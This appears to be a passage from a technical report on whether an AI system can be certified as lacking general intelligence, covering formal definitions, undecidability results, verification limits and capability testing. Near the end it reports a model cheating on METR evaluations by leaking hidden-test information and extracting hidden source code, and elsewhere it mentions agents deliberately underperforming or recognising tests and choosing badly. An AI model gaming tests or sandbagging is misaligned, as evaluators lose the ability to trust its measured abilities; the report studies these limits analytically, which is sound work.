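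Majumdar's main claim is that no notion of AGI is independent of the task distribution μ. If an agent does better on one task than on another and the threshold is set between its two scores, the agent passes when μ puts all the weight on the first task and fails when μ puts it all on the second.

The claim also draws on the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for optimisation in 1997. For example, if three switches each either light a lamp or don't, there are eight possible arrangements. A learner sees what the first two switches do and has to predict the third. If all eight arrangements are equally likely, as in Hibbard's equally weighted environments, the first two switches give no information about the third, and every learner is right half the time. A learner can do better only if some arrangements are likelier than others, for example because switches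 in the same room tend to work alike. Calling a system a good learner therefore assumes something about what it will have to learn.

That is a good reason to state a distribution, but it doesn't count against universal intelligence, whose weights already serve as one. In Majumdar's terms, choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing μ. Legg and Hutter's definition does, however, lack a budget.

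Some verdicts don't depend on the distribution. Majumdar proves that, for a finite list of tasks, the lowest average score any distribution can give an agent is its score on its worst task. By the same reasoning (this step is derived here), the highest is its score on its best task. If general intelligence means an average of at least θ, a system that scores below θ on every listed task can be certified as lacking it, whatever the distribution over the list. No distribution allows that certification for a system that scores at least θ on every task.

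The distribution of tasks matters for systems in between, which include most specialists. Suppose a transcriber scores 0.95 on transcription and zero on everything else, and the threshold θ is 0.5. It counts as general whenever transcription makes up more than about 53 per cent of the tasks. Majumdar also calls predictions of when AGI will arrive "category errors". This is fair when a forecaster doesn't specify the tasks, but forecasters can specify them.

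### How far the mix has to shift

Even a modest shift in the task distribution can reverse a verdict that an agent meets the breadth condition. Majumdar measures such shifts by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of tasks. Multiplying every task's probability in μ by 1 − η, then adding η to the probability of a single task that the agent fails, gives a new distribution at most η away from μ. The agent now fails with probability at least η, so it no longer meets the breadth condition if η is greater than δ.

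In an example made up for this report, an office assistant handles letters and bookkeeping but fails at contracts. The breadth condition allows it to fail on 5 per cent of tasks.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 60% | 58% |
| Bookkeeping | 36% | 36% |
| Contracts | 4% | 6% |
| Share of tasks failed | 4% | 6% |
| Meets the breadth condition? | Yes | No |

The two distributions are only 2 percentage points apart. In June a verifier could certify the assistant as non-general because its users had started asking for more contracts, even though nobody had changed the assistant since January.

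Majumdar concludes that arbitrarily small shifts can reverse a verdict, but the proof covers only shifts larger than δ. A bound derived here from the definition of the distance is more useful to a verifier. A shift of size d can change an agent's failure rate by at most d, so the verdict on an agent that fails on a share f of the tasks can't change until the distribution has moved by at least the difference between f and δ. The assistant is only 1 point from the limit in either month, so a small shift could reverse its verdict. A system that fails on 40 per cent of tasks would keep its certificate until the mix had shifted by at least 35 points. The verifier can state this margin in the certificate.

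The margin covers gradual changes in demand, but not a user who picks tasks to suit the system. Someone who uses a general office assistant only to write malicious software has shifted the task distribution almost as far as possible.

The margin also determines how much a sample of tasks can settle. Majumdar claims that no finite sample can decide the question for every possible μ with a worst-case error rate below one half. The proof compares a distribution on which the agent meets the condition with a second one, which gives more than δ of the weight to a task that the agent fails. But suppose the agent never fails under the first distribution, δ is 5 per cent, and the failed task has a weight of 10 per cent in the second. That task then turns up at least once in 100 draws with a probability of 99.997 per cent, so an evaluator could easily tell the two distributions apart. The claim is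 nearly right for borderline agents, because no sample of a fixed size reliably separates a failure rate of 4.999 per cent from one of 5.001. (Majumdar also argues, from Rice's theorem, that no program can decide the property for every agent from its code.)

### Every problem that a person can provably solve

A definition can require success on all tasks rather than on tasks drawn from a distribution. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) consider systems that either answer a problem or say "don't know". They call a system AGI if it can solve, with non-zero probability, each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. In a revised version for the FORC 2026 conference, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, they keep the definition but call the property "human-level reasoning".

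Under this definition, a single problem that people can provably solve and the system never can is enough to certify that the system lacks general intelligence. Panigrahy and Sharan show how to construct such a problem for a large class of systems. They call a system safe ("accurate" in the revision) if it never gives a false answer, though it may abstain, and trusted if people assume that it is safe. They prove that a system that is both safe and trusted can't be AGI.

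The simplest version of the proof concerns a system A that always halts and always gives the same output for the same input. A's task is to determine whether a given program halts on every input. Consider a program G that runs A on G's own code. If A outputs that G always halts, G loops forever. If A outputs anything else, G halts immediately.

1. Suppose A answers that G always halts. Then G runs forever, so the answer is false. A safe system never gives a false answer, so A doesn't give this one.
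2. G therefore always stops at once.
3. A can't answer that G fails to halt either, since that would also be false. It has to abstain.
4. Anyone who trusts A can follow steps 1 and 2, and so has a proof that G halts. A can never give that answer.

For systems that use randomness or may run forever, the program takes as input another program P and a record of A's run on P. If the record is valid and ends with the verdict that P always halts, the program runs P on the same input and returns a different result. Suppose some possible run of A approved this program. Given its own code and the record of that run as input, the program would have to return a result different from its own output. This is a contradiction, so no such run exists, and the probability that A solves the problem is zero.

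This is a proof of non-generality. Testing a randomised system couldn't provide one, because a thousand failed attempts would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that its chance of success is below about 0.3 per cent.

The result also holds for questions about a finite number of steps. In another version, the program runs A on the question of whether the program will halt within T steps, and halts only if A's output is "no". There is a short proof that the program doesn't halt within T steps, but a deterministic safe system must abstain unless it runs for nearly T steps. With T equal to 10^18, a computer that performs a billion steps per second would need more than 31 years. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for finding paths through very large graphs. They also relax the ban on false answers, and require only that the system's stated probability of halting be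 within 0.25 of the true one. For any such system that always finishes, they show that it always abstains on some program that provably halts at least 99 per cent of the time.

Although the proof is rigorous, the certificate would reassure few people. A safe and trusted system could design better drugs, discover more theorems and break into more computers than any human, and the verifier could still certify it as non-general because of one self-referential program. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case and that such a system could solve a vast number of interesting problems. The developer could add the right answer about G to the system, but this would create a new system, A′, and the same construction would produce a new program that A′ can't solve. Every safe and trusted system is therefore non-general in this sense.

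The definition is also too generous to systems that make mistakes, by an argument original to this report. A program that answers "halts" or "doesn't halt" by tossing a coin solves each such problem with probability one half. It therefore counts as AGI for that task and can't be certified as not AGI, even though a careful superhuman system would be.

The result also depends on whether people trust A. If A never errs but nobody assumes so, Step 1 doesn't give anyone a proof about G, so G is no longer a problem that a human has provably solved. When people start to trust A, they acquire the proof and A stops being general, although its code hasn't changed. The certificate is also only as reliable as the assumption that A never errs. Panigrahy and Sharan allow trust to rest on testing, but a single false answer to any question would invalidate the argument. A verifier therefore can't use the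 theorem to show that a language model lacks general intelligence if the model sometimes gives wrong answers.

Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from the argument of the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that Gödel's theorem shows human mathematicians can do things no machine can. A standard objection to Lucas and Penrose is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound. This objection doesn't apply to Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem, because it compares people only with systems that those people already assume never err.

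### Multi-step goals and the world model behind them

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines generality over goals in a single environment. The environment has finitely many states. Each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent always sees the current state and chooses its actions without randomness.

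A simple goal is to reach a certain state, either immediately or eventually. Goals can be combined in sequence or as alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that has to repair a machine through a fixed series of steps, or else find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent is general, with failure rate δ and depth n, if for every goal of depth at most n

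P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds).

If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 90 per cent of the time, a general agent must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time. This kind of condition is called a regret bound because it limits how far the agent falls short of the best. Deep Blue would fail this condition in the world of chess, because it pursued only one goal and couldn't, for example, be told to move its king to the far corner.

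Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices contain a model of its environment. Their procedure recovers p, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, just by giving the agent goals and watching what it does:

1. Ask the agent to go to s, take action a and return, and to repeat this n times.
2. Let it choose between two ways to succeed. Either a leads to s′ at most r times, or it does so more than r times.
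3. Raise r from 0 to n and note when the agent switches from the second option to the first.
4. Divide that value of r by n to estimate p.

If p is 0.3 and there are 100 repetitions, the median number of times that a leads to s′ is 30. The best possible agent chooses "more than r" while r is below 30, and "at most r" from then on. A less capable agent may switch somewhat too early or too late, but the regret bound limits by how much. The estimate p̂ satisfies

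|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where n now stands for the depth of the goals. For p = 0.5, δ = 0.2 and a depth of 51, the error is at most 0.11. At a depth of 201 it is at most 0.056. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must encode p to within 0.05 if it can do this for goals of depth 2,001.

Nothing similar holds for short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal for every goal one step ahead even though its choices give no information about the probabilities.

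### What a failed extraction would show

The reasoning from here on is this report's own, except where it names a source. By the theorem, every general agent yields an accurate model, so an agent whose model is too inaccurate isn't general. Suppose the verifier knows that p is 0.5 and wants to rule out generality with δ = 0.2 and a depth of 51. If the procedure returns 0.8, the error is 0.3, which exceeds the permitted 0.11, so the verifier can certify that the agent isn't general at that δ and depth.

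To produce such an estimate with 100 repetitions, the agent would have switched at r = 80. At r = 60, it would therefore still have chosen the option that requires a to lead to s′ more than 60 times, which succeeds about 2 per cent of the time, over one that succeeds about 98 per cent of the time. That one choice violates the regret bound. The extraction systematically searches for such mistakes and needs no access to the agent's weights.

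A verifier who doesn't know p can look for contradictions instead. An agent that is general at depth 201 is also general at depth 51, so the estimates from both depths must be close to the same true value. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, when δ is 0.2 the error is at most 0.056 at depth 201 and 0.112 at depth 51, and the estimates can differ by no more than 0.168. If one is 0.3 and the other is 0.6, the agent isn't general at depth 201.

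These certificates hold only under the theorem's assumptions. If the environment changes between tests, two contradictory estimates may each have been right when they were made. If the agent can't see the full state or chooses its actions at random, the theorem doesn't apply to it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of these assumptions. It covers environments that the agent sees only in part, and it extends the result to less general agents by using only goals that combine two different sub-goals. This helps a verifier because a failed extraction rules out more when the theorem requires less of the agent.

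Failure on rare events proves little, because an agent can treat a rare event as impossible and still satisfy the bound. For example, if the event's probability p is 0.01, δ is 0.2 and the depth is 51, the permitted error is 0.022, which is larger than the probability itself.

A failed extraction also doesn't prove that the agent lacks a world model. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent could know its environment well but plan badly, and then their procedure might miss what it knows. An agent could also recognise the test goals and deliberately choose badly. The certificate would still be correct, since the definition requires success on every goal, but the agent might still be highly competent at every goal outside the test.

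The experiments suggest that this concern arises in practice. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. At every goal depth and amount of training they tested, the agent failed completely on some goals. A verifier who searched for a failed goal could therefore have certified every agent as non-general, including those that did well on average. The extraction test would have missed agents that lack the property, because a simplified version of the procedure still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

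### A definition that no program can meet

Mappouras and Rossides (2025), in *On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence*, define AGI as the ability to innovate in some field in a way that unlocks new and previously unknown functional capabilities. They claim to prove that no algorithm can show a functional capability it didn't have at the start. They conclude that an AI model can only display, combine and rearrange the capabilities it already has, so no program is AGI.

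If they are right, every program can be certified as lacking general intelligence under their definition, just as every program can be certified as falling short of AIXI's score. The certificate would therefore not distinguish a pocket calculator from a system that could design a pandemic virus.

How much the claim rules out depends on what "already present" means. A learning program that can't play chess when it starts may play well after a million games. If its ability counts as present from the start because the code and the games together determined the result, then everything a program does was present in the same sense. Restricting a program to combinations doesn't prevent harm either, since new malicious software is a combination of familiar instructions.

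## Rice's theorem and the programs that can still be checked

A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 implies that, for most definitions that some programs meet and others don't, no single method can correctly classify every program. Several papers conclude from it that nobody can reliably tell whether a machine is intelligent, general or safe, but the theorem rules out less than most of them suggest.

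Rice's theorem concerns semantic properties, which depend only on what a program does, not on how its code is written. "Answers 10 when given 2, 4, 6, 8" is a semantic property. "Has fewer than 100 lines" is not, because two programs that behave identically can differ in length. According to the theorem, if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

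### A general agent that may never start

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the standard proof, which is easy to adapt to general agents. The adapted proof starts with a definition under which some program G is general and a program that never acts is not.

1. Choose any program P and any input w. Write an agent A that first runs P on w and ignores the result. If P halts, A behaves exactly like G from then on.
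2. If P halts on w, A makes the same choices as G, so A is general.
3. If P never halts on w, A never acts, so A is not general.
4. Suppose some program could decide for every agent whether it is general. Given A, it would reveal whether P halts on w. No program can do that for every P and w, so no such program exists.

Let P be the search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. A certificate that this A is not general would then prove the conjecture.

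An argument derived here shows that the construction also rules out a weaker kind of method, which would eventually confirm that an agent is not general whenever that is true, but could run forever on general agents. Given A, such a method would confirm that P never halts whenever that is true, and no method can do that for every program. So any method that never issues a false certificate will fail to certify some programs that are not general, however long the verifier waits.

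### One method for all programs, or a proof about one

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the same method to show that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will harm people. Its test case is a program that runs an arbitrary computation and harms people only if the computation halts. The paper then applies Rice's theorem to intelligence and concludes that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived".

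Alfonseca and colleagues apply the theorem to any property that some machines have and others lack. This is too broad, since the number of states a machine has is such a property, and anyone can count them. More importantly, their conclusion doesn't follow. The theorem rules out a single method that is right about all programs, but it doesn't rule out a proof about one particular program. They acknowledge this for halting, noting that people can predict what some programs will do. They also expect even the best check for harm to have a small error rate, but a method that may answer "unknown" can avoid errors altogether.

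Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, had already used Rice's theorem to show that no program can verify for every agent that it follows a given set of rules. He points out that proofs by hand are still possible. For example, it is easy to prove that an agent complies if it never outputs an action. He expects proofs for more capable agents to take a lot of work, because developers would need a new proof after every change to the code. If the agent learns, the proof also has to cover every series of inputs it might learn from.

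Gumbau Mezquita claims that safety and generality are in tension. He considers systems that rewrite their own code, and argues that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for those whose behaviour has stopped changing. He calls a system "general" if it can rewrite itself without restriction. A language model with fixed weights would therefore count as narrow even if it could write software and diagnose diseases, so his result concerns a different property from the ones a verifier would usually want to rule out.

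He proves that, for certain rewriting rules, no algorithm can decide for every system whether the next rewrite will preserve its safety status. A counterexample derived here shows that a system can still keep changing and have a lasting certificate. In this example, a system is safe if it always answers with a number and never answers 100, and each rewrite adds 1 to all its answers. His theorem applies to this rule, which turns a safe system that always answers 99 into an unsafe one that always answers 100. But a system that starts by answering 101 to everything will answer 102 after the first rewrite, 103 after the second, and so on, so its behaviour keeps changing but it never answers 100.

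### Whether speed is part of intelligence

Rice's theorem applies only if generality is a semantic property. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, suspects that intelligence is not one, because speed matters. He imagines a version of ChatGPT that gives the same answers but takes a year to produce each one. If this version is not intelligent, then intelligence depends on more than the answers. Fox therefore rejects the conclusion that Alfonseca and colleagues draw from Rice's theorem and considers it an open question whether intelligence is decidable.

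Whether he is right depends on the definition. Legg and Hutter's definition leaves out speed, so "scores at least θ" is a semantic property under it. If a definition sets a time limit for each action, the property is not semantic in this sense.

Fox acknowledges that non-semantic properties can be undecidable too. An argument derived here shows that a time limit for each action does not remove the problem, because the agent's future is still unlimited. The argument uses a late starter, an agent that runs P for one more step each time it has to act. It presses the same button until P halts, and behaves like G from then on. Each action takes only slightly longer than it would take G. When generality depends on long-run average reward and agents can always recover from early mistakes, the late starter is general if P halts, even after a trillion steps. If P never halts, the late starter presses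 one button forever, so it is not general. Deciding whether it is general would again decide whether P halts.

### Agents with a fixed budget

Majumdar considers agents with a fixed total budget, so their future is limited. An agent is admissible if it stays within given limits on computation, memory and time. His Theorem 7.1 states that no program can decide for every admissible agent whether it is AGI in his sense. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, but Rice's theorem is about all programs. Proving Rice's theorem requires agents like A, which may run P for longer than any budget allows and are therefore not admissible.

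If every task has a fixed maximum length and there are finitely many possible observations, brute force can settle the question, by an argument derived here. The verifier runs a deterministic agent on every possible sequence of observations, stops it whenever the budget runs out, and records its actions. Majumdar assumes that a program can simulate an agent's interaction with a task up to the budget's limits. The verifier can then use the record to calculate the agent's average score on each task, and so the share of tasks it fails. If there are infinitely many tasks and their probabilities are computable, the verifier can stop once the remaining tasks are too improbable to change the verdict. Only an agent whose share of failed tasks is exactly at the limit might never get a verdict. Majumdar's other conditions, such as learning from limited practice, also concern behaviour within the budget.

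Majumdar's framework allows endless tasks, but his budget limits total time as well as the computation for each action, so no admissible agent can act forever. If the budget limited only computation per action, the late starter would make these tasks undecidable.

Theorem 7.1 therefore doesn't follow in the case that matters most in practice. The remaining obstacle is computing time, as these figures show for a computer that tests a billion sequences per second.

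| Possible inputs at each step | Steps | Sequences | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | About 10^15 | 13 days |
| 2 | 100 | About 10^30 | 40 trillion years |
| 50,000 | 10 | About 10^47 | 3 × 10^30 years |

With yes-or-no observations and 50 steps, a deterministic policy faces 2^50 sequences, which a large computer could work through. Each further step doubles the number. The last row is closer to a language model, which processes text in pieces called tokens and may have a vocabulary of 50,000. Possible ten-token prompts outnumber chess positions, which Gumbau Mezquita puts at about 10^44. He uses chess as an example of a finite problem that nobody could solve by exhaustive search.

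Checking a single task can take far less work. A deterministic policy running on a deterministic task produces only one sequence of observations, so one run is enough. The full table is necessary only if the certificate has to cover every possible environment of that length.

A complete table of an agent's behavior over 50 steps certifies what the agent does during those steps, but it doesn't show that the agent is narrow. Even a short lookup table can come close to AIXI's score if late rewards count for little. The verifier still has to choose a definition of intelligence and calculate the agent's score from the table. If the definition weights environments by Kolmogorov complexity, those weights are uncomputable even when the table is complete.

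### Methods that may answer "unknown"

Examining a program's code without running it on every input takes less computation. Such an analysis is sound if its positive verdicts are always right, and incomplete if it sometimes can't reach a verdict. A sound analysis for non-generality returns "not general" or "unknown". Rice's theorem implies that any method that gives correct verdicts and always finishes must return "unknown" for infinitely many programs. If there were only finitely many, adding a list of the right answers for them would produce a method that decides every case, which the theorem rules out.

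One simple analysis checks whether the code ever reads its input. If it doesn't, and it uses no random numbers, the program's actions form a fixed list. This certifies only that the program can't respond to its environment. Even a fixed list earns some reward, so the verifier would also have to show that no fixed list reaches the threshold to conclude that the program is not general.

Interval analysis tracks ranges of numbers through a program. Suppose a program reads a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs x − x², and the verifier has to prove that the output never exceeds 0.5. This is true, since the largest output is 0.25, when x is 0.5. But the analysis records only that x and x² each lie between 0 and 1, and ignores that one depends on the other. It therefore computes an output range of −1 to 1, and because that range extends above 0.5, the verifier returns "unknown".

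The verifier can get a better answer by dividing the range of x into quarters:

| Range of x | Largest x | Smallest x² | Upper bound on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.4375 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1 | 0.5625 | 0.4375 |

No bound exceeds 0.5, which proves the claim for all of the infinitely many values of x. But the method needs exponentially more computation as the number of inputs grows. Dividing the range of each of 100 inputs into quarters gives 4^100 combinations, or about 10^60. A practical analysis would have to divide only the ranges that matter and accept "unknown" as the answer for the rest.

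### Languages without endless loops

A verifier can avoid analysing arbitrary programs by requiring developers to use a restricted language. One such language allows only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts. Every program in this language halts on every input, so checking that a program follows the language's rules proves that it always responds.

This does not limit generality much. AIXItl's set-up and each of its actions take a limited number of steps, which the program could calculate in advance, so a developer could write AIXItl in this language. A developer could also write any agent that would respond within, say, 10^100 steps, by adding a counter that stops it at that point.

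Long-run generality remains undecidable under this restriction, by an argument derived here. If G can be written in the language, so can the late starter. At its nth action, the late starter runs P from the beginning for n steps, which needs only a loop whose length is set before it starts. Every action therefore finishes, but whether the agent ever starts behaving like G still depends on whether P halts.

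Limiting memory can make a policy checkable. If a deterministic policy has 1,000 internal states and its deterministic environment also has 1,000, together they have at most a million combinations. Some combination must therefore recur within a million steps, and everything repeats from then on. A verifier who can read the code can trace it for that long and calculate the long-run average reward exactly, which is impossible for someone who sees only a record of the agent's behaviour. If chance plays a part, the verifier can get the average by solving a system of equations. The late starter doesn't fit in a fixed memory if P keeps needing more space.

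But a memory of only 300 bits has 2^300 possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 137 billion bits. Every computer with a fixed memory is a finite-state machine, including those that run the most capable models, so a proof that a system has finitely many states excludes almost no systems. Such a proof is useful only when there are few enough states to examine, or when the verifier can group them.

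### What a fixed-depth transformer cannot compute

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have a more specific limit. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that, in a single pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only functions in the class TC⁰, assuming its arithmetic precision grows no faster than logarithmically with input length. TC⁰ consists of the functions that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can compute, using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on.

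Suppose someone shuffles five cups by swapping two at a time, and the network must name the final order after reading the list of swaps. Complexity theorists widely believe that no TC⁰ circuits can solve this task for lists of every length, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, a verifier can certify that no fixed-depth transformer of this kind always gets the order right in one pass.

The limit largely disappears if the network is allowed to write down intermediate results. It can then write the order of the cups after each swap, so each pass has to handle only one swap. In 2024 Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of intermediate steps is allowed to grow polynomially with the length of the input, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. A certificate for a single pass therefore wouldn't cover a harness that feeds the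 network's output back into it.

In 2025 Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers can also track changes of this kind if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. With the cups, combining neighbouring swaps in pairs halves the list each round, so 1,000 swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. If each round took two layers, 40 layers would be enough for a million swaps. A network with a fixed depth may therefore fail only on lists longer than anyone would give it.

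The certificate would show that a system lacks general intelligence only under a definition that requires success on lists of every length. People wouldn't meet that definition either, since nobody can follow a million swaps without error. Under a definition based on average performance, failure on very long lists might hardly change the score.

### How far proofs reach into trained networks

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets an exact specification. Researchers disagree about how much it can do for AI. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that it is the only path to controllable AGI. Dalrymple and colleagues propose proving that an AI system satisfies a safety specification within a mathematical model of the world.

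Critics object that the proof is only as reliable as the model it is based on. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for example, used formal verification to rule out certain kinds of internal fault in the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they could not prove that the landing would succeed. Defenders reply that many of the proposals concern much narrower questions, such as whether a DNA synthesiser can produce any of a given set of pathogens, and that checking this doesn't require simulating the human body.

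Alfonseca and colleagues argue that existing techniques work only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and would be useless for a machine whose input is the state of the world. Jilk says designers can verify microprocessors because the specification usually stays fixed during the work, but he expects specifications for general intelligence to keep changing. Fox is somewhat more hopeful. Citing Stuart Russell, he points out that people choose what to build and don't have to accept whatever machine they are given. But he worries that developers understand very little of how their most advanced systems work.

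The objection about modelling the physical world is weaker against a certificate of non-generality than against a certificate of safety. The property to be proved usually concerns reward in mathematically defined environments, so the proof needs no model of human biology or the weather, but no proof can show whether that property matters in the real world.

The size of the network is a bigger problem. Many networks consist of units that either pass on their input (on) or output zero (off). If the verifier knows which units are on, the rest of the calculation is linear and easy to analyse. But a network with 300 such units has up to 2^300, or about 10^90, on-off patterns. A verification tool can often exclude most of them without checking each one if the question concerns a small range of inputs, such as whether slight changes to one photograph can change its label. A claim that a system lacks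 general intelligence concerns every input, including long histories from which the system could learn, and large models have millions of units.

### Verified parts around an unverified network

Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that alignment should be built into an AI system's architecture. They propose assembling the system from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, and requiring that it always halts. Gumbau Mezquita objects that this makes it possible to check only one fixed, finite system at a time. A theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 implies that no algorithm can decide for every safety property whether it holds in all finite configurations, and a system that rewrites itself might turn into any of them. This objection is not serious for a frozen program, because the certificate has to cover only one configuration. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive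 search can settle that case in principle, though it may take impossibly long.

Building from verified parts has a different weakness when the goal is to certify non-generality. By an argument derived here, certifying that each part is non-general doesn't certify that the whole system is. A NAND gate, which outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise, is about as narrow as a device can be. But engineers can build an entire computer from NAND gates, and that computer can run a general agent if one exists and fits in its memory. Some other properties do carry over from the parts to the whole. If two programs always halt, running one after the other always halts, and if no part can use the network, neither can the whole.

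A verified part can limit what the whole system does. Jilk describes a "deontological governor", a filter that checks each proposed action against a set of rules and replaces any action that breaks them. The filter may be simple enough to verify by hand even if the agent isn't, and the proof still holds when the agent learns or developers change the agent's code. A developer could add a similar filter to the speech transcriber, so that it outputs only a single digit after each recording. Anyone could then prove that the deployed system never prints a poem or a computer program in response to a single recording, whatever the network has learned.

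The strictest useful gate would let out only one bit at a time. Alfonseca and colleagues mention Roman Yampolskiy's proposal to limit a confined AI to yes-or-no answers. It is easy to prove that a gate enforces this limit, but the limit does not restrict how much a user can obtain from many answers. A user could ask the system to write a program and then ask about each bit in turn, obtaining a 1,000-character program after 8,000 answers.

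## Bounding the ability of a real system

Proofs rarely cover everything a large trained network might do, so a verifier usually has to rely on tests. Tests are better at showing that a system can do something than that it can't. A program that wins a fair game of chess has shown that it can win at least sometimes. If it loses, it may lack the ability, but the prompt may also have been unclear, a tool may have crashed or the time limit may have been too short. A success therefore gives a lower bound on ability, while a failure shows only that the system didn't succeed in one test setup. On ARC-AGI-3, changing two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score almost fivefold. A system may also underperform on purpose, in which case its failures don't show what it is unable to do.

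Careful evaluators try to remove accidental failures. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, describes how it does this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff choose a harness and fix spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set and check whether it had enough computation to finish. This deals with the causes of failure that METR can find, but it can't show that no better harness exists.

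### What 300 failures prove

Suppose a system attempts tasks 300 times and never succeeds. If the attempts are independent and the true success rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)^300. The highest success rate that is still plausible at the 95 per cent level makes that probability 5 per cent (this calculation and the others under this heading are derived here):

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

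If a system fails all of about 300 trials, the verifier can state with 95 per cent confidence that its success rate is below about 1 per cent. With no successes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so a limit of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 failures.

The trials have to be independent, but repeated runs of the same task usually aren't. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If 300 trials consist of six runs on each of 50 tasks, in the worst case the verifier has only 50 independent results. The upper limit on the share of tasks the system can do is then 5.8 per cent.

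A limit of 1 per cent on the success rate may also be too high. At that rate, someone who can recognise a success and try again has a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts.

The limit also applies only to the harness in the test. For example, a system that gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time completes the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts, so 300 trials will probably all fail, and the limit of 1 per cent is correct. If a harness then checks each step and allows up to five attempts at it, the same model's success rate rises to 97 per cent per step and 73 per cent for the whole task.

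A verifier can test several harnesses without losing statistical confidence. Suppose the verifier issues a certificate only if the system fails all 300 trials in each of ten harnesses. If the system's true success rate in one of them is above 1 per cent, it would fail all 300 trials there less than 5 per cent of the time, so the chance of a false certificate is still below 5 per cent. The certificate doesn't cover harnesses that weren't tested.

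It also does not cover other kinds of tasks. METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects results across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data released by OpenAI and Google, that models do much worse on real research work than on benchmarks. If he is right, a model that fails a tidy benchmark task will probably also fail the messier real version, which would help a verifier, but only within the same field.

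### Three readings of one model

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the task length at which it predicts the model will succeed half the time. To find this length, METR estimates how long human experts take on each task and fits a curve to the model's success rate against those times. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and obtained three very different results, depending on how it scored cheating.

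METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

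| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

If a certificate required the whole interval to lie below 50 hours, Sol would receive one under METR's usual scoring rule but not under the other two.

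METR usually counts a run in which the model cheats as a failure, which is sensible for measuring what a model has shown it can do. For an upper bound, the verifier should count it as a success, by an argument derived here. The run doesn't reveal whether the model could have done the task honestly, so the verifier has to allow for the possibility that it could. The cheating may also be an important ability itself, since someone worried about cyberattacks would want to know that a model can extract hidden source code. But counting these runs as successes puts the result above 16 hours, where METR considers measurements with these tasks unreliable, so the verifier has no usable number.

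METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, because other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. The upper bound on Sol's ability therefore came from expert judgement and extrapolation. METR also warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information.

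The human task times used to calculate the horizon are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Sol's lowest reading could then be anywhere from 5 to 26 hours, before allowing for chance. The doubling time of horizons is more stable, and changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

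A horizon is also harder to estimate in some ranges than in others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the systems. A small change in a system's success rate could therefore change its estimated horizon a lot within this range, which makes it a bad place to set a threshold.

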